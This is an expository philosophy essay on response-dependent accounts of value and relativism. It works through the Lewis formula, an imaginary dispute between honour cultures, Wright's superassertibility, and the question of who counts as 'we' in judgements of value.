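# Response-Dependent Accounts of Value: Relativism, the Reference Group and Convergence under Ideal Reflection

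## The formula that defines value by response, and what relativism means here

Response-dependent accounts of value belong to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what claims about good and bad are about and what, if anything, makes them true. These accounts hold that a thing is good because certain people would respond to it favourably in certain circumstances. Its goodness is a fact about the thing that depends partly on people, much as a mushroom's being poisonous depends partly on the digestive systems of those who eat it. But two groups might respond in opposite ways to the same act, even after learning everything relevant and thinking it through as well as anyone can. The act then seems to be good only for one of the groups, or not good at all, unless the theorist can find a reason to exclude one group. Whether response-dependent accounts can avoid relativism depends on how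 they can handle such cases.

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989, as Pettit (2005) records in *Response-Dependence Theories*, but the idea is older. In the seventeenth century, John Locke described colours, tastes and smells as "secondary qualities", powers in objects to produce sensations in us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* traces how Francis Hutcheson and David Hume extended the comparison to virtue and vice. Hume was inconsistent, placing virtue in the perceiver's mind in one passage and equating it in another with a power to produce love or pride, which is much closer to the modern view.

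### The formula, for colour and for value

The general formula is:

*x is good if and only if subjects S would have response R to x under conditions C.*

Colour is an easier case than value. A thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red to someone with ordinary eyesight in daylight.

It is also roughly true that a thing is square if and only if it would look square to normal observers in normal conditions. But observers see the thing as square because it is square, whereas on this view how things look to us settles what counts as red. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, takes this contrast from Crispin Wright and compares it with the puzzle in Plato's *Euthyphro* about whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them.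 Either way, the gods love all and only the pious acts, so an "if and only if" statement cannot by itself show that a property depends on responses.

Choosing S and C generously does not repair this. A shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circularity, in perfect conditions, would believe it circular. That is certain but trivial, since the right-hand side already presupposes facts about circles. Wright therefore requires a description of S and C that does not amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right", and then asks whether we can still know the formula to be true without investigation. We cannot in the case of squareness, because we had to learn from experience that well-lit square things look square to average viewers. The claim is that we can in the case of redness. The same restriction applies to value, where it is harder to respect because words like "reasonable"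 and "undistorted" can bring in the very values that the formula should explain.

Johnston himself came to doubt that the formula fits our ordinary concept of red. We want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red. If being red just is being such as to look red, the explanation seems to become "it is such as to look red because it is such as to look red". Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied that asking why the tomato looks red can mean asking why it has the power to look red at all or why it looks red on this occasion, and that the power can explain the latter. Pettit also suggests that "red" may name a physical property of surfaces, and that our responses may only explain why the word came to name that property. Yates fairly objects that this is a theory about words and concepts, which leaves the nature of redness open. For value, the usual reading is the stronger one, on which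 being good *is* the power to draw the response, and this reading raises the question of relativism most directly.

The formula puts very few limits on what can fill each slot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately absurd example in which an act's wrongness depends on whether J. Edgar Hoover would snicker at it just after waking up. Serious candidates for S include people as they are, people improved in ways that can be described without moral words, and virtuous people. R might be desire, approval, an emotion such as blame, or a judgement that the thing is good. C covers what the subjects know, how vividly they imagine it and how well they reflect. An account must also specify how many of the subjects must respond. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (Vallentyne 1995) sets out a version in which *any* being of the specified sort would respond in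 the specified manner, so a single dissenter who meets the conditions defeats the claim.

The best-known version for value is David Lewis's. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989), he proposes that a thing counts as a value, provided it belongs to the right category, exactly when we, in ideal conditions, would be disposed to value it. He then asks what kind of attitude valuing is, which category of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily.

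### Why philosophers want it

Defining value by response is attractive partly because it allows for facts about value without adding anything strange to the world. Lewis reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, which we have to believe in anyway. This also makes it less mysterious how anyone finds out what is good, since people's responses reveal their dispositions. A person can still be wrong about what she would value if she knew more, so the view does not make every opinion about value true. *Response-Dependent Realism* accordingly counts such theories as realist in a modest sense, which requires only that moral judgements be capable of truth, while a more robust realism requires more.

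Another argument for response-dependence starts from the variety of wrong acts. Jesse Prinz lists lying, hoarding, polluting, molesting and many others, and asks what they have in common apart from our disapproval. If the answer is nothing, a theorist who identifies wrongness with a property independent of our responses will need a very long, unsystematic list to specify that property. This counts against the rival view but doesn't refute it, since someone may still find a common feature.

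The deepest reason for defining value by response concerns the link between moral judgement and action. In the 1989 symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith sets out three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. Beliefs and desires are distinct, so it is hard to see how holding a moral belief could guarantee having a desire. The response-dependent answer is that moral beliefs are themselves about desires. To believe that an act is right is to believe that one would desire to do it under suitable conditions.

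Even on this account, a person may believe that she would want to help if she were thinking clearly, and still not want to. Smith accepts that tiredness, despair or apathy can have this effect. He claims only that someone who judges an act desirable and has no motive at all to do it is to that extent irrational. So the link between value and motivation depends on the person being rational, and therefore on what rationality requires.

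### Two communities and an insult

In an imaginary community called the Ridge, people approve of answering a serious insult with force and think less of anyone who lets it pass. In another, the Valley, these attitudes are reversed. Suppose the two communities still differ when everyone in both is fully informed. They all know how often a blow leads to a feud, what it does to the person struck, and how their own customs arose, and they have imagined life in the other community in detail.

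Suppose too that all of them have reached reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has adjusted particular judgements and general principles to each other until they agree. In its demanding or "wide" form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, the person also takes into account a broad range of rival principles, arguments and background theories. A Ridge woman might begin with the principle that one must always defend one's standing, notice that she would never hit a child for being rude, and narrow the principle to insults between adults. A Valley man might begin by rejecting all force and end by allowing it against an attack. Their outlooks are each coherent but conflict with each other.

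The example of the Ridge and the Valley is modeled on a real case. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed higher rates of certain kinds of violence among white people in the American South, compared with the North, to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They traced it to settlers from herding economies, where a reputation for retaliation helped to protect one's cattle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reports that John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich take this to be a plausible case of "radical" disagreement, meaning disagreement that would persist in ideal circumstances. They are right to be tentative, because Cohen and Nisbett's evidence doesn't show that the people concerned had reflected systematically on their views. It is therefore uncertain whether the real disagreement is radical, but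 the one between the Ridge and the Valley is stipulated to be.

### Four things that go by the name of relativism

Relativism proper is a claim about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines the metaethical version as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgments is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "It is good to answer an insult with force" would then be true for the Ridge and false for the Valley, with no further question about which group was right. Stojanovic, in *Relativism*, compares this to motion. The Eiffel Tower is at rest relative to a nearby building and moving relative to the sun, and nobody thinks it must also be at rest or moving absolutely. She cautions that a relativist holds only that *some* moral claims vary in truth this way, which critics often miss. This does not imply that every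 claim, including a defence of genocide, is true under some admissible set of norms.

Whether value is relative is a separate question from whether it depends on minds. The claim that a diamond is worth a thousand dollars is true whoever makes it, even though the diamond's worth depends on us. Conversely, someone might hold that different castes have different duties and that this is simply how the universe is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, which gives both examples, concludes that the opposite of relativism is absolutism, and that objectivity is a separate issue. Egan (2021), in *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, recalls a similar point from Gideon Rosen about the property of being disposed to annoy fox terriers. Having this property is a matter of how something relates to one particular kind of creature, but facts about it don't seem second-rate.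 So a response-dependent account need not be relativist. If every human being would respond alike under ideal conditions, value would depend on us and be the same for all of us.

"Relativism" sometimes refers to a view about what speakers claim when they use a sentence. Two people who say "I live here", one in Paris and the other in Tbilisi, make different claims. Perhaps "good" works like that. A Ridge speaker who calls retaliation good would be saying that Ridge people would approve of it, and a Valley speaker who denies that it is good would be saying that Valley people would not. Both would be right, and they would not be contradicting each other. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, calls this view indexical relativism and discusses its difficulty with disagreement. Many philosophers now call it contextualism and reserve "relativism" for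 the view that the two speakers affirm and deny the same claim, whose truth varies. On both views retaliation is good for the Ridge but not good without qualification, which is why the older usage covers both.

People also use "relativism" to mean that value would change if our responses did. Suppose that overnight everyone on Earth, Ridge and Valley alike, came to approve of cruelty to animals. The two groups would agree, but if S means whoever is alive at the time, the formula would make cruelty to animals good from then on. Yates quotes Simon Blackburn's reply that such a change "just means that everyone has deteriorated". Lewis denies that his theory has quite this implication, but concedes that "it comes too close for comfort". A rigid account, which uses our actual responses, prevents this change in value, whereas a flexible account lets value follow the new responses. Neither account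 addresses the case of two groups whose responses already differ.

Finally, different people may have different normative reasons, which are reasons that favour or justify an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes these from motivating reasons, the ones for which a person in fact acts. If a Ridge man strikes a neighbour because he misheard a compliment as an insult, the supposed insult is his motivating reason, but it does not justify the blow. Smith uses an example of Philippa Foot's in which a man who wants to go home should catch the noon train. If he stops wanting to go home just before noon, it is no longer true that he should catch it. His reason depended on his desire, so a man with different desires would have had different reasons.

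On the Humean view of reasons, all reasons depend in some such way on the agent's own desires after sound deliberation. A Ridge man might then have a reason to hit back where a Valley man has none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes Sharon Street's theory, which is of this kind, as open to a kind of relativism about practical reasons. The label can mislead, because a person's reasons depend on his own desires, but the truth of a claim about those reasons doesn't depend on who makes it. "He has a reason to catch the noon train" is true of a man who wants to go home and false of a man who wants to stay, whoever says it. Similarly, a drug can be good for one patient and dangerous for another without doctors needing a relative notion of truth. Ridge and Valley people could therefore agree completely about who has reason to do what.

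Getting from there to relativism about value requires a further premise that connects value with reasons. If "good" means "what everyone has reason to favour", then retaliation is not good, and this result is not relative. If it means "what people like the speaker have reason to favour", then "retaliation is good" means different things on the Ridge and in the Valley. Still, there is some reason not to stop at the list. Smith points out that a citizen of Leningrad can admit that he loves Leningrad only because he grew up there, and has no quarrel with a Berliner who loves Berlin. Few people who fight for justice could say the same about justice, because they think that those who do not care about it are making a mistake. Smith's own analysis of moral reasons therefore requires that all rational agents converge.

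### How the result depends on S and C

To apply the formula to the Ridge and the Valley, let R be approval, and let a claim about a group require the approval of everyone in it.

| Subjects S | Conditions C | Is it good to answer an insult with force? |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge people | Full information and reflection | Yes |
| Valley people | Full information and reflection | No |
| The speaker's own community | Full information and reflection | "Yes" is true when a Ridge speaker says it, "no" when a Valley speaker does |
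| Everyone in both communities | Full information and reflection | No, and letting the insult pass is not good either |
| Everyone in both communities | Ordinary conditions, with a shared false belief that an unanswered insult invites robbery | Yes |
| Everyone in both communities | Reflection that counts as ideal only if it ends in rejecting violence | No, and letting the insult pass is good |

Taking S to be everyone avoids relativism, but it means that neither course of action is good. One such case is not a serious problem. If people diverged like this over everything, though, no claim that something is good would be true. The result would be an error theory, the view that claims ascribing value aim at truth but are never true, which is how an atheist thinks of claims about what God wants. Narrowing S to one community allows things to have value again, but only value for that community.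 One could also relax the demand for unanimity and count what most people would approve of, but then what is good might depend on which community had more children.

C matters just as much. In ordinary conditions the two communities agree, because Valley people share the false belief about robbery and approve of force because of it. Full information removes the belief and ends the agreement, so better conditions can divide people as well as unite them. In the last row, everyone agrees whatever they were like beforehand, but only because nobody who still approves of force counts as having reflected properly. A Ridge philosopher could just as easily write the opposite requirement into C and get the opposite answer.

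## Which response counts: desire, valuing or stable judgement

In the verdicts on the Ridge and the Valley, the relevant response was approval. "Approval" is vague, and what it covers matters for relativism. If approval is a kind of desire, a Ridge woman and a Valley man can differ without either being wrong about anything, just as two people can want different things for dinner. If it is a judgement, one of them thinks that retaliation is good and the other thinks that it is not, so they contradict each other.

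### Wanting to want

Plain desire is a poor candidate. A smoker who is trying to give up may badly want a cigarette, see nothing good in smoking, and wish the craving would go away. Lewis takes valuing to be desiring to desire. On this view, the smoker does not value smoking, because he desires a cigarette but does not desire to desire it. If he wishes he felt like going for a run, he values running, even though he never feels like it. The proposal explains valuing without using the word "good", as Lewis's reduction of value to psychology requires, and it ties valuing closely to motivation.

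But people can desire to desire something without valuing it. If a laboratory pays volunteers who crave cigarettes, a student who needs the money may want to want a cigarette. The obvious repair is to count only second-order desires held for their own sake. This excludes the student's desire, but perhaps not that of a novelist who has never smoked and would like to have a craving simply for the experience. She need not think that cigarettes are good in any way.

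People can also value something without desiring to desire it. A small child values her brother's company, although she has probably never had a desire about her own desires. One could reply that she would want to go on wanting his company if asked, but this replaces an attitude she has with one she would have. A nurse might be glad to stop caring about her patients' pain, because caring keeps her awake, and still think that relieving it matters more than almost anything. Perhaps she has conflicting second-order desires, but depression is harder to explain in this way. Smith quotes Michael Stocker on people who see "all the good to be won or saved" but lack the will or desire to pursue it. Many of them want their desires back. In a severe depression even that wish may go, and it seems wrong to conclude that a mother in this state no longer values her children's happiness.

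It is also unclear why second-order desires should determine what someone values. Suppose the smoker's wish to lose his craving comes from a puritanical upbringing, and he wants to be rid of that wish too. His third-order desire opposes his second-order one, and a fourth might oppose the third. Most of us would settle what he values by asking what he *thinks* of smoking, which suggests that valuing depends partly on judgement.

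### Whether desire is already a judgement

If desiring something were the same as believing it good, the choice between the two would not matter. *Desire Beyond Belief* describes Lewis's precise version of this idea, the "Desire-as-Belief Thesis". In its simplest form, the strength of a person's desire for A equals the probability he gives to A's being good. Lewis argued that this cannot be right, because the two quantities do not stay equal as people learn things.

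Let A be the claim that a certain Ridge man will retaliate tomorrow, and G the claim that his retaliating would be good. He gives each a probability of 1/2 and treats them as independent, so each of the four possible combinations has a probability of 1/4. According to the thesis, the strength of his desire for A equals the probability of G, which is 1/2. In the decision theory that Lewis uses, how much he wants A depends on how good he expects things to be if A is true, so the strength must also equal the probability of G given A. That is 1/2 too, so the two requirements agree. Now he learns that at least one of A and G is true, which leaves three equally likely combinations. The probability of G rises to 2/3, but the probability of G given A is still 1/2, and his desire for A cannot have both strengths.

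Most critics have accepted the proof but disputed how much it rules out. It is compatible with looser connections between desire and judgement, such as Smith's view that rational people tend to want what they judge desirable. Still, it is a good reason to treat the two as separate candidates for R.

### What reason supports

In the 1989 symposium, Johnston proposes that something is a value if and only if substantive reason supports valuing it. He contrasts substantive reason with a thinner kind of reasonableness, which requires only that people know the facts, have consistent attitudes and take suitable means to their ends. A man could meet those requirements and care only about how many spoons he owns. If all of us were like him under ideal conditions, Lewis's formula would make owning spoons valuable. On Johnston's proposal, we could still ask whether there is any reason to care about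 spoons so much.

He can use the word "reason" because he is not attempting a reduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives his 1989 definition of a response-dependent concept as one that is interdependent with concepts of people's responses under certain conditions. On that definition, we might need the idea of value to understand valuing as much as we need the idea of valuing to understand value.

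The drawback is that anyone who wonders whether retaliation is good will wonder just as much whether reason supports valuing it. Accounts on which good things *merit* a response have a similar difficulty. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, bans "whatever it takes" descriptions of the response as well as of the subjects and conditions, and "whatever attitude there is good reason to have" comes close to being one. The proposal also doesn't settle the question of relativism. The Ridge and the Valley cannot both be right about what to value if the same reasons apply to everyone, but perhaps they can if reasons depend on each person's desires, as Humeans hold.

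### Judging that something is good

A third option is to let R be the judgement itself:

*x is good if and only if subjects S would judge that x is good under conditions C.*

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Crispin Wright favours judgement as the response because reactions like nausea and amusement are too coarse for subjects such as morality. To judge, in his sense, is to endorse what a sentence asserts. Judgement fits the cases that troubled Lewis's proposal. The smoker judges that smoking is not worth it, and the nurse and the depressed mother judge that something is good even though they are too tired to want it.

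Judgement has the opposite weakness, since a person can judge something valuable and be unmoved by it. Smith takes up Philippa Foot's comparison with etiquette. Someone can recognise the norm that a letter written in the third person should get a reply in the third person and not care about it at all. Smith thinks that judgements about what is desirable must be different, because we make them to decide what to do, and deliberation would be pointless if we could conclude that an option was desirable and then ask "so what?". In later work, Johnston also connects judgement with feeling, arguing that someone who has never been moved by beautiful or horrific things is ignorant of those values, though a cool appraisal may be the right response on a given occasion.

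The more obvious worry is that "good" appears on both sides of the formula. Someone could not learn what "good" means from it, because she would already have to understand the word to understand what the subjects judge. If she replaced the word with the right-hand side, she would get "x is such that S would judge that S would judge that S would judge...", and would never eliminate "good". So the formula does not reduce value to psychology, as Lewis's is meant to do.

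An account can be informative even if it uses the word it is explaining. Shells are money if and only if people treat them as money, and this tells us something about money. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, makes the same point about jokes. It is harmless to say that something is funny if and only if observers in appropriate conditions find it funny. But requiring the observers to have a good sense of the funny would ruin the account, since that is what it was supposed to explain.

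Wright considers the moral judgement that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. A competent judge must look into Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, pay full attention, and make no mistake of logic or non-moral fact. Someone with no moral sense could do all this, so Wright adds that the judge must be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments. But we cannot say who is suitable without already knowing something about what is right and wrong, so the judge's verdict no longer settles it. A judge of colour, by contrast, needs normal eyes and the concept of red, and we can describe her without assuming that any particular thing is red. Wright concludes that moral values are not analogous to colours in this respect.

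Jaffro raises a further problem for Smith's claim that rational people are moved by their moral judgements. If "fully rational" partly means "moral", the claim is only that we would be moved if we were moral, and it loses much of its interest as an explanation of motivation. An account is therefore weakened if it relies on "good" to describe the subjects or the conditions, but not if it repeats the word when describing the response.

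### Making stability exact

A single judgement is a weak basis for value. A Ridge man might judge today that a blow was good and change his mind tomorrow, when he hears what it did to the victim. The natural remedy is to count only stable judgements, and Wright has an exact notion of stability, which he calls superassertibility. As he defines it in *Truth in Ethics* (Wright 1995), a claim is superassertible if some state of information justifies it and the justification survives however anyone enlarges or improves that state. More formally:

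*P is superassertible if and only if there is an attainable state of information I such that I, and every improvement on I, warrants P.*

This is much more demanding than never changing one's mind. If Ridge elders have approved of retaliation for centuries only because none of them ever counted the dead, their judgement is not stable in Wright's sense, since the count might remove the warrant for it. Holding on to the judgement stubbornly would not make it stable, because the justification has to last. Wright contrasts superassertibility with the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce's notion of truth as what inquirers would be justified in believing at the ideal limit of inquiry, when they had all the relevant information. There may be no such limit, and superassertibility requires only that the justification last for as long as inquiry continues.

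Wright suggests that moral truth might consist in this kind of durable justification, at least for those who see no sense in moral facts that a careful and receptive person could never recognise. He does not claim that everyone's justified judgements will converge. Moral thinking may gradually lead people to agree, or its standards may belong to particular cultures or periods. If the standards are local in this way, Wright leaves it to sociologists to find out how many people can be brought to share them.

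### Two judgements that are both stable

Let P be the claim that it is good to answer an insult with force. The Ridge and the Valley show how P and its negation can both be superassertible.

1. A Ridge philosopher starts from a principle about defending one's standing, which she has narrowed to insults between adults. By her standards this warrants P. A Valley philosopher starts from a principle against force, with an exception for self-defence, which warrants not-P.
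2. They exchange everything they know about feuds, injuries and the history of their customs. Both revise some of their views. By the terms of the example, P remains warranted for her and not-P for him.
3. Each learns that the other still disagrees, and why. This would undermine their confidence if it revealed a mistake, but neither of them can find one.
4. If nothing they could ever learn would change this, every improvement on her position warrants P and every improvement on his warrants not-P.

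Both judgements are then stable, although they contradict each other. This could not happen if some state of information improved on both starting points, because that state would have to warrant both P and not-P. So whether both judgements can be stable depends on whether the two positions can be combined. Facts about feuds are easy to combine, but principles and approvals may not be.

Wright (2006), in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, uses two thinkers, Hero and Heroine, to discuss this possibility. There may be several equally defensible ways to combine what they have, each of which discards something. Some combinations may support P and others not-P, and Wright sees no way to rule out that this continues indefinitely. Superassertibility would then be "relative to a starting point". Strictly, this also requires Hero's starting point to affect what counts as an improvement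 for him. If both kinds of combination were improvements for both thinkers, each judgement would lose its warrant on some routes of improvement, so neither would be stable. Hero's starting point plausibly has this effect if he has no reason, by his own standards, to discard the principle that Heroine rejects.

Wright thinks matters of taste are simpler. A person's enjoyment of rhubarb entitles him to call it delicious, and there is no clear sense in which he could pool that enjoyment with another person's disgust. Learning that the other person dislikes it need not defeat his claim. If approval plays the same part in judgements about honour, the Ridge and the Valley will not merge either.

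### What follows for truth

Stability cannot simply be truth here. In *Response to Commentators* (1996), Wright accepts that "not P" must be true exactly when P is not true. If stability from *some* starting point were enough for truth, P and not-P would both be true, which violates this principle. In 2006 Wright suggested a form of relativism proper, on which truth in such cases might itself be relative, so that P is true for one thinker and false for the other.

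One could instead require stability from *every* starting point, so that P fails. In reply to James Van Cleve, Wright says that where claims can be true only if evidence for them is available, the negation of any claim that fails to meet the standard is true. It would follow that neither retaliation nor letting the insult pass is good. The same result followed when S included everyone in both communities.

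One could also leave the matter open. Wright said in 1995 that when a disagreement about what is funny is intractable, we would hesitate to call either opinion true. *An Alternative to Relativism* uses the name "divergentism" for the view that moral claims can be true, deep moral disagreement is possible and relativism is false, and notes that Wright once defended it. This position is attractive if deep disagreements are rare, but it offers little help to the two philosophers, who want to know what to do about insults.

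A realist will object that someone in a stable disagreement may still be wrong. Wright, in *Replies Part III*, imagines a tribe that forecasts the weather by casting dice. Two members cast them properly and get conflicting forecasts, but the weather will still prove at least one of them wrong. Similarly, two scientists whose background theories affect what they take themselves to observe might each arrive at a theory that nobody can improve, and a realist can say that even the best method has led one of them to a false theory. But anyone who holds that stable judgement *makes* a thing good cannot give this reply, because on that view nothing corresponds to the weather. The Ridge philosopher can still call Valley people cowardly. Wright allows this as long as she accepts that the failing is a moral one, which people can recognise only from within a moral outlook. The Valley philosopher can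 criticise her in the same way.

Wright has since given up his relativist proposal. In *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement* (Wright 2021), he says that relativising truth cannot preserve genuine disagreement. For matters of taste, he now prefers a very thin notion of truth, on which calling someone's opinion false records disagreement without accusing them of any fault.

He also lists things that can defeat "this is fun" without defeating "I am enjoying it". One is instability in one's own reactions, as when someone enjoys bridge on some evenings and is bored by it on others. Another is a lack of agreement. A man on a roller coaster says the ride is terrific fun, sees that his companions look ill, and then says only that he is enjoying it. If Valley people are to the Ridge philosopher what those companions are to him, their dissent defeats her judgement, and hers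 defeats theirs. If they are more like strangers on another ride, neither judgement defeats the other. The definition of stability does not determine which comparison is right, because that depends on whose responses bear on the judgement.

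## Who "we" are

Whether the Valley's dissent counts against a Ridge judgement depends on who "we" are, the fourth of the five questions Lewis asks about his formula. The dissent counts if "we" includes both communities, but not if a Ridge speaker means only Ridge people by it.

Lewis lets the reference group vary. In a passage quoted in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law* (Marques 2019), he says that when he calls something a value, he means that all mankind are disposed to value it. Failing that, he means that everyone alive today is, or everyone except "some peculiar people on distant islands", and so on through smaller groups, down to the two people in the conversation and finally himself. He calls this commitment conditionally relative, or "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise".

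So Lewis's theory is relativist only if people's dispositions differ, and whether they do is a question for psychology. Peter Railton thinks "conditional relationalism" would be a better name, because it fits Lewis's pluralism and his delight in human variety. On a relational view, something is a value only in relation to some person or group, just as someone is an aunt only in relation to a niece or nephew. If people's dispositions differed, things would be values for particular groups, and everyone could agree about which groups those were.

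Every group on Lewis's list includes the speaker, so none of them would agree in valuing something that she would not value. The last group contains only her, so it would agree whenever she would value the thing. If a claim of value is true as long as at least one of the groups would agree, then it is true exactly when the speaker would value the thing herself. Other people's responses affect how widely her claim holds, but they can never make it false. Lewis may be content with this, since he wants speakers to have something to fall back on. But someone who says that kindness is good does not usually think that her claim would be just as true if she were the only person who cared about it.

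### The speaker, and people like the speaker

If a group values something only when all its members would value it, adding a member can remove things from the group's values but never add any. So no group that includes the speaker has more values than the speaker alone.

Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, places Lewis near this end of the scale. Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", which Nolan takes to mean, roughly, that what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes. Lewis also said that our moral aims are egocentric, but Nolan explains that he used the word broadly enough to cover concern for one's family, country or fellow inhabitants of the planet, so the view is not selfish.

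If "we" includes only the speaker, nobody else has to agree with her. She still has to find out what she would value if she imagined the thing fully, and she may get this wrong. A man who has always wanted to live alone on a mountain might stop valuing the idea once he vividly imagined a winter there.

Egan observes that differing thoughts about a less than fully objective subject may belong to different people or to one person at different times. On full reflection, a woman might value adventure above security at twenty and security above adventure at sixty. If both responses count, neither ranking holds for her, but if only her present response counts, the ranking that holds for her changes over her life.

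López de Sa understands Lewis's "we" as those who are disposed to value exactly as the speaker does on the particular issue at stake. In his example, someone called Santi tells him a lie, and he supposes that he is disposed on reflection to value this lie, "and hence we are". This inference is perfectly safe on his definition, because the group excludes anyone who would respond differently, but it would be reckless if "we" meant human beings, or even his friends.

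Everyone in the group would therefore value exactly what the speaker would, which makes their agreement trivial. The formula gives the same verdicts as it does for the speaker alone, so "we" provides no independent check on her. If a Ridge woman learned that every other human being would reject retaliation on reflection, she could still truly say that "we" would value it, because the group would contain only her.

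The size of the group varies from issue to issue. The same woman might belong to a group that includes nearly everyone on the issue of torturing children, and to a group of a few thousand on duelling. So "we" are not a community with a common outlook, since two people who belong together on one issue may be on opposite sides of the next.

This reading does have an important advantage. López de Sa quotes Lewis's account of the link between value and motivation, on which a person in ideal conditions will value whatever is a value if he belongs to "the appropriate 'we'". The link holds only for members. López de Sa's definition makes the speaker a member whatever she is like, so under ideal reflection she would value anything she correctly calls good. A definition that picks out a larger group can keep this guarantee only by requiring unanimity, which leaves fewer values, or by excluding people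 who dissent.

### A culture

If we define a culture by its values, agreement about those values is trivial again. If we instead define it by language, descent or territory, its members may disagree in ways they didn't expect, so we have to find out whether they would agree on reflection.

Upbringing makes some responses more alike. Marques and García-Carpintero (2014), in *Disagreement about Taste*, cite research showing that cultures differ widely in what they find disgusting, and Elizabeth Cashdan's argument that children have a sensitive period for learning about food in their first two or three years. But they hold that personal quirks also shape our standards. In their opening example, two restaurant critics whose tastes are as refined as anyone can expect, judging in the best circumstances, still disagree about whether Noma is better than Mugaritz.

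Even a small profession with shared training can divide in this way. Marques describes *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit from the grandfather he had killed. The statute on wills did not mention murderers. Judge Earl, writing for the majority, argued that the legislators could not have intended a murderer to benefit from his crime. Judge Gray, dissenting, read the statute literally and found no exception in it.

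Ronald Dworkin used Riggs v. Palmer against theories on which the law of a place is whatever its officials accept as law. Judges like Earl and Gray disagree about what makes something law. If law required their shared acceptance, there would be no law where they disagreed, but Dworkin thinks there plainly is. A similar argument can be made against defining value by what a whole culture would accept, but it is weaker, because a court has to decide who gets the farm, while a culture might have no shared view about, for example, whether to forgive an unfaithful husband.

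When members of a culture respond differently, a speaker can instead speak for a subculture whose members agree. She then has to choose which similarities matter. A woman who grew up in the Valley and married into a Ridge family belongs in some sense to both communities, and the formula gives her no reason to speak for one rather than the other. If she picks the community that would respond as she does, she has returned to López de Sa's group.

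### Humankind

The idea of a human being does not guarantee that all humans would value the same things on reflection. In *Disagreeing in context*, Marques (2015) leaves whether they would to sociology, history and anthropology, and suggests that taste may vary more than morality. In 2019 she was more pessimistic about uniformity, citing clear variation in taste and humour, and differences between cultures' moral codes.

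These differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because they concern what people value now, while Lewis's formula concerns what they would value under ideal conditions. Two peoples might treat their elderly very differently only because one of them has false beliefs about the afterlife. Equally, people who agree now might disagree if they learned more.

Marques and García-Carpintero consider how words of taste could have one meaning for everybody. If human responses were uniform enough, "tasty" could stand for the property of pleasing human beings in suitable circumstances. They think Karl Schafer may be right that people agree widely about some basic foods for evolutionary reasons, but they deny that the agreement extends to something like raw whale blubber for breakfast. In such cases, they argue, a word with this single meaning would not pick out a definite property. It would then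 be unclear what a person who praised the blubber was claiming, which is a different problem from the claim being false.

One could let the typical human being set the standard and ignore unusual ones. John MacFarlane objects that people who call food tasty would then be either chauvinistic or overconfident about how it tastes to the typical person. Marques and García-Carpintero reply that philosophers show the same confidence after careful thought, so it is not far-fetched to attribute it to everyone else. They add that a speaker who is challenged can always retreat to "tasty to me". That retreat is reasonable in a dispute about the taste of blubber, but less satisfying in one about cruelty, where the speaker seems to give up most of what she wanted to say.

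Even if all humans agreed on what to value, we can imagine beings who would not. If intelligent Martians valued different things on full reflection, there would be human values and Martian values. Lewis's list starts with all mankind, so the "absolute" end of his conditional relativism is absolute only among human beings.

### Every possible rational agent

The largest group is all possible rational agents, including those who do not exist. Johnston's man who cares only about how many spoons he owns belongs to it, unless there is something irrational about him. So does a man who cares only about saucers. The two men value nothing in common, so if a thing is good only when every possible rational agent values it, nothing is good.

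No survey could establish agreement on this scale, because surveys cover only people who exist, and some other possible agent might always disagree. A philosopher would have to prove that rationality itself requires certain values, so that the spoon collector has made a mistake in reasoning. The philosopher could instead call agents "rational" only if they value kindness, or include kindness in the description of an ideal observer, a figure associated with Roderick Firth. Agreement about kindness would then follow as easily as it does in López de Sa's group, because dissenters would again not count as members.

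If rational agents diverge, the analysis of value might still be correct. Smith notes that someone can offer a dispositional account and also hold that no claims about value are true, which would make the account an error theory.

### Ninety-seven people out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people live on an island, all in ideal conditions. Ninety-seven value keeping promises to people who have died, and three do not. Each islander calls keeping such promises good if he himself values it and denies that it is good if he does not.

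| Who "we" are | Is keeping these promises good? | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| All the islanders | No | The three |
| Most of the islanders | Yes | The ninety-seven |
| Those like me | "Yes" is true when one of the ninety-seven says it, "no" when one of the three does | All 100 |

The psychological facts are the same in every row, but changing the meaning of "we" changes the number of people who are mistaken from ninety-seven to three to none.

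Under "all", three people, or even one, can prevent something from being good. This makes values very scarce in large groups. If each islander independently had a 97 per cent chance of valuing a given thing, the chance that all 100 would value it is about 5 per cent (0.97^100). For 1,000 people it is less than one in ten trillion. Real people's dispositions are not independent, since people share a biology and learn from one another. But the calculation shows that a wide group can be expected to have values only if something makes its members respond alike almost without exception.

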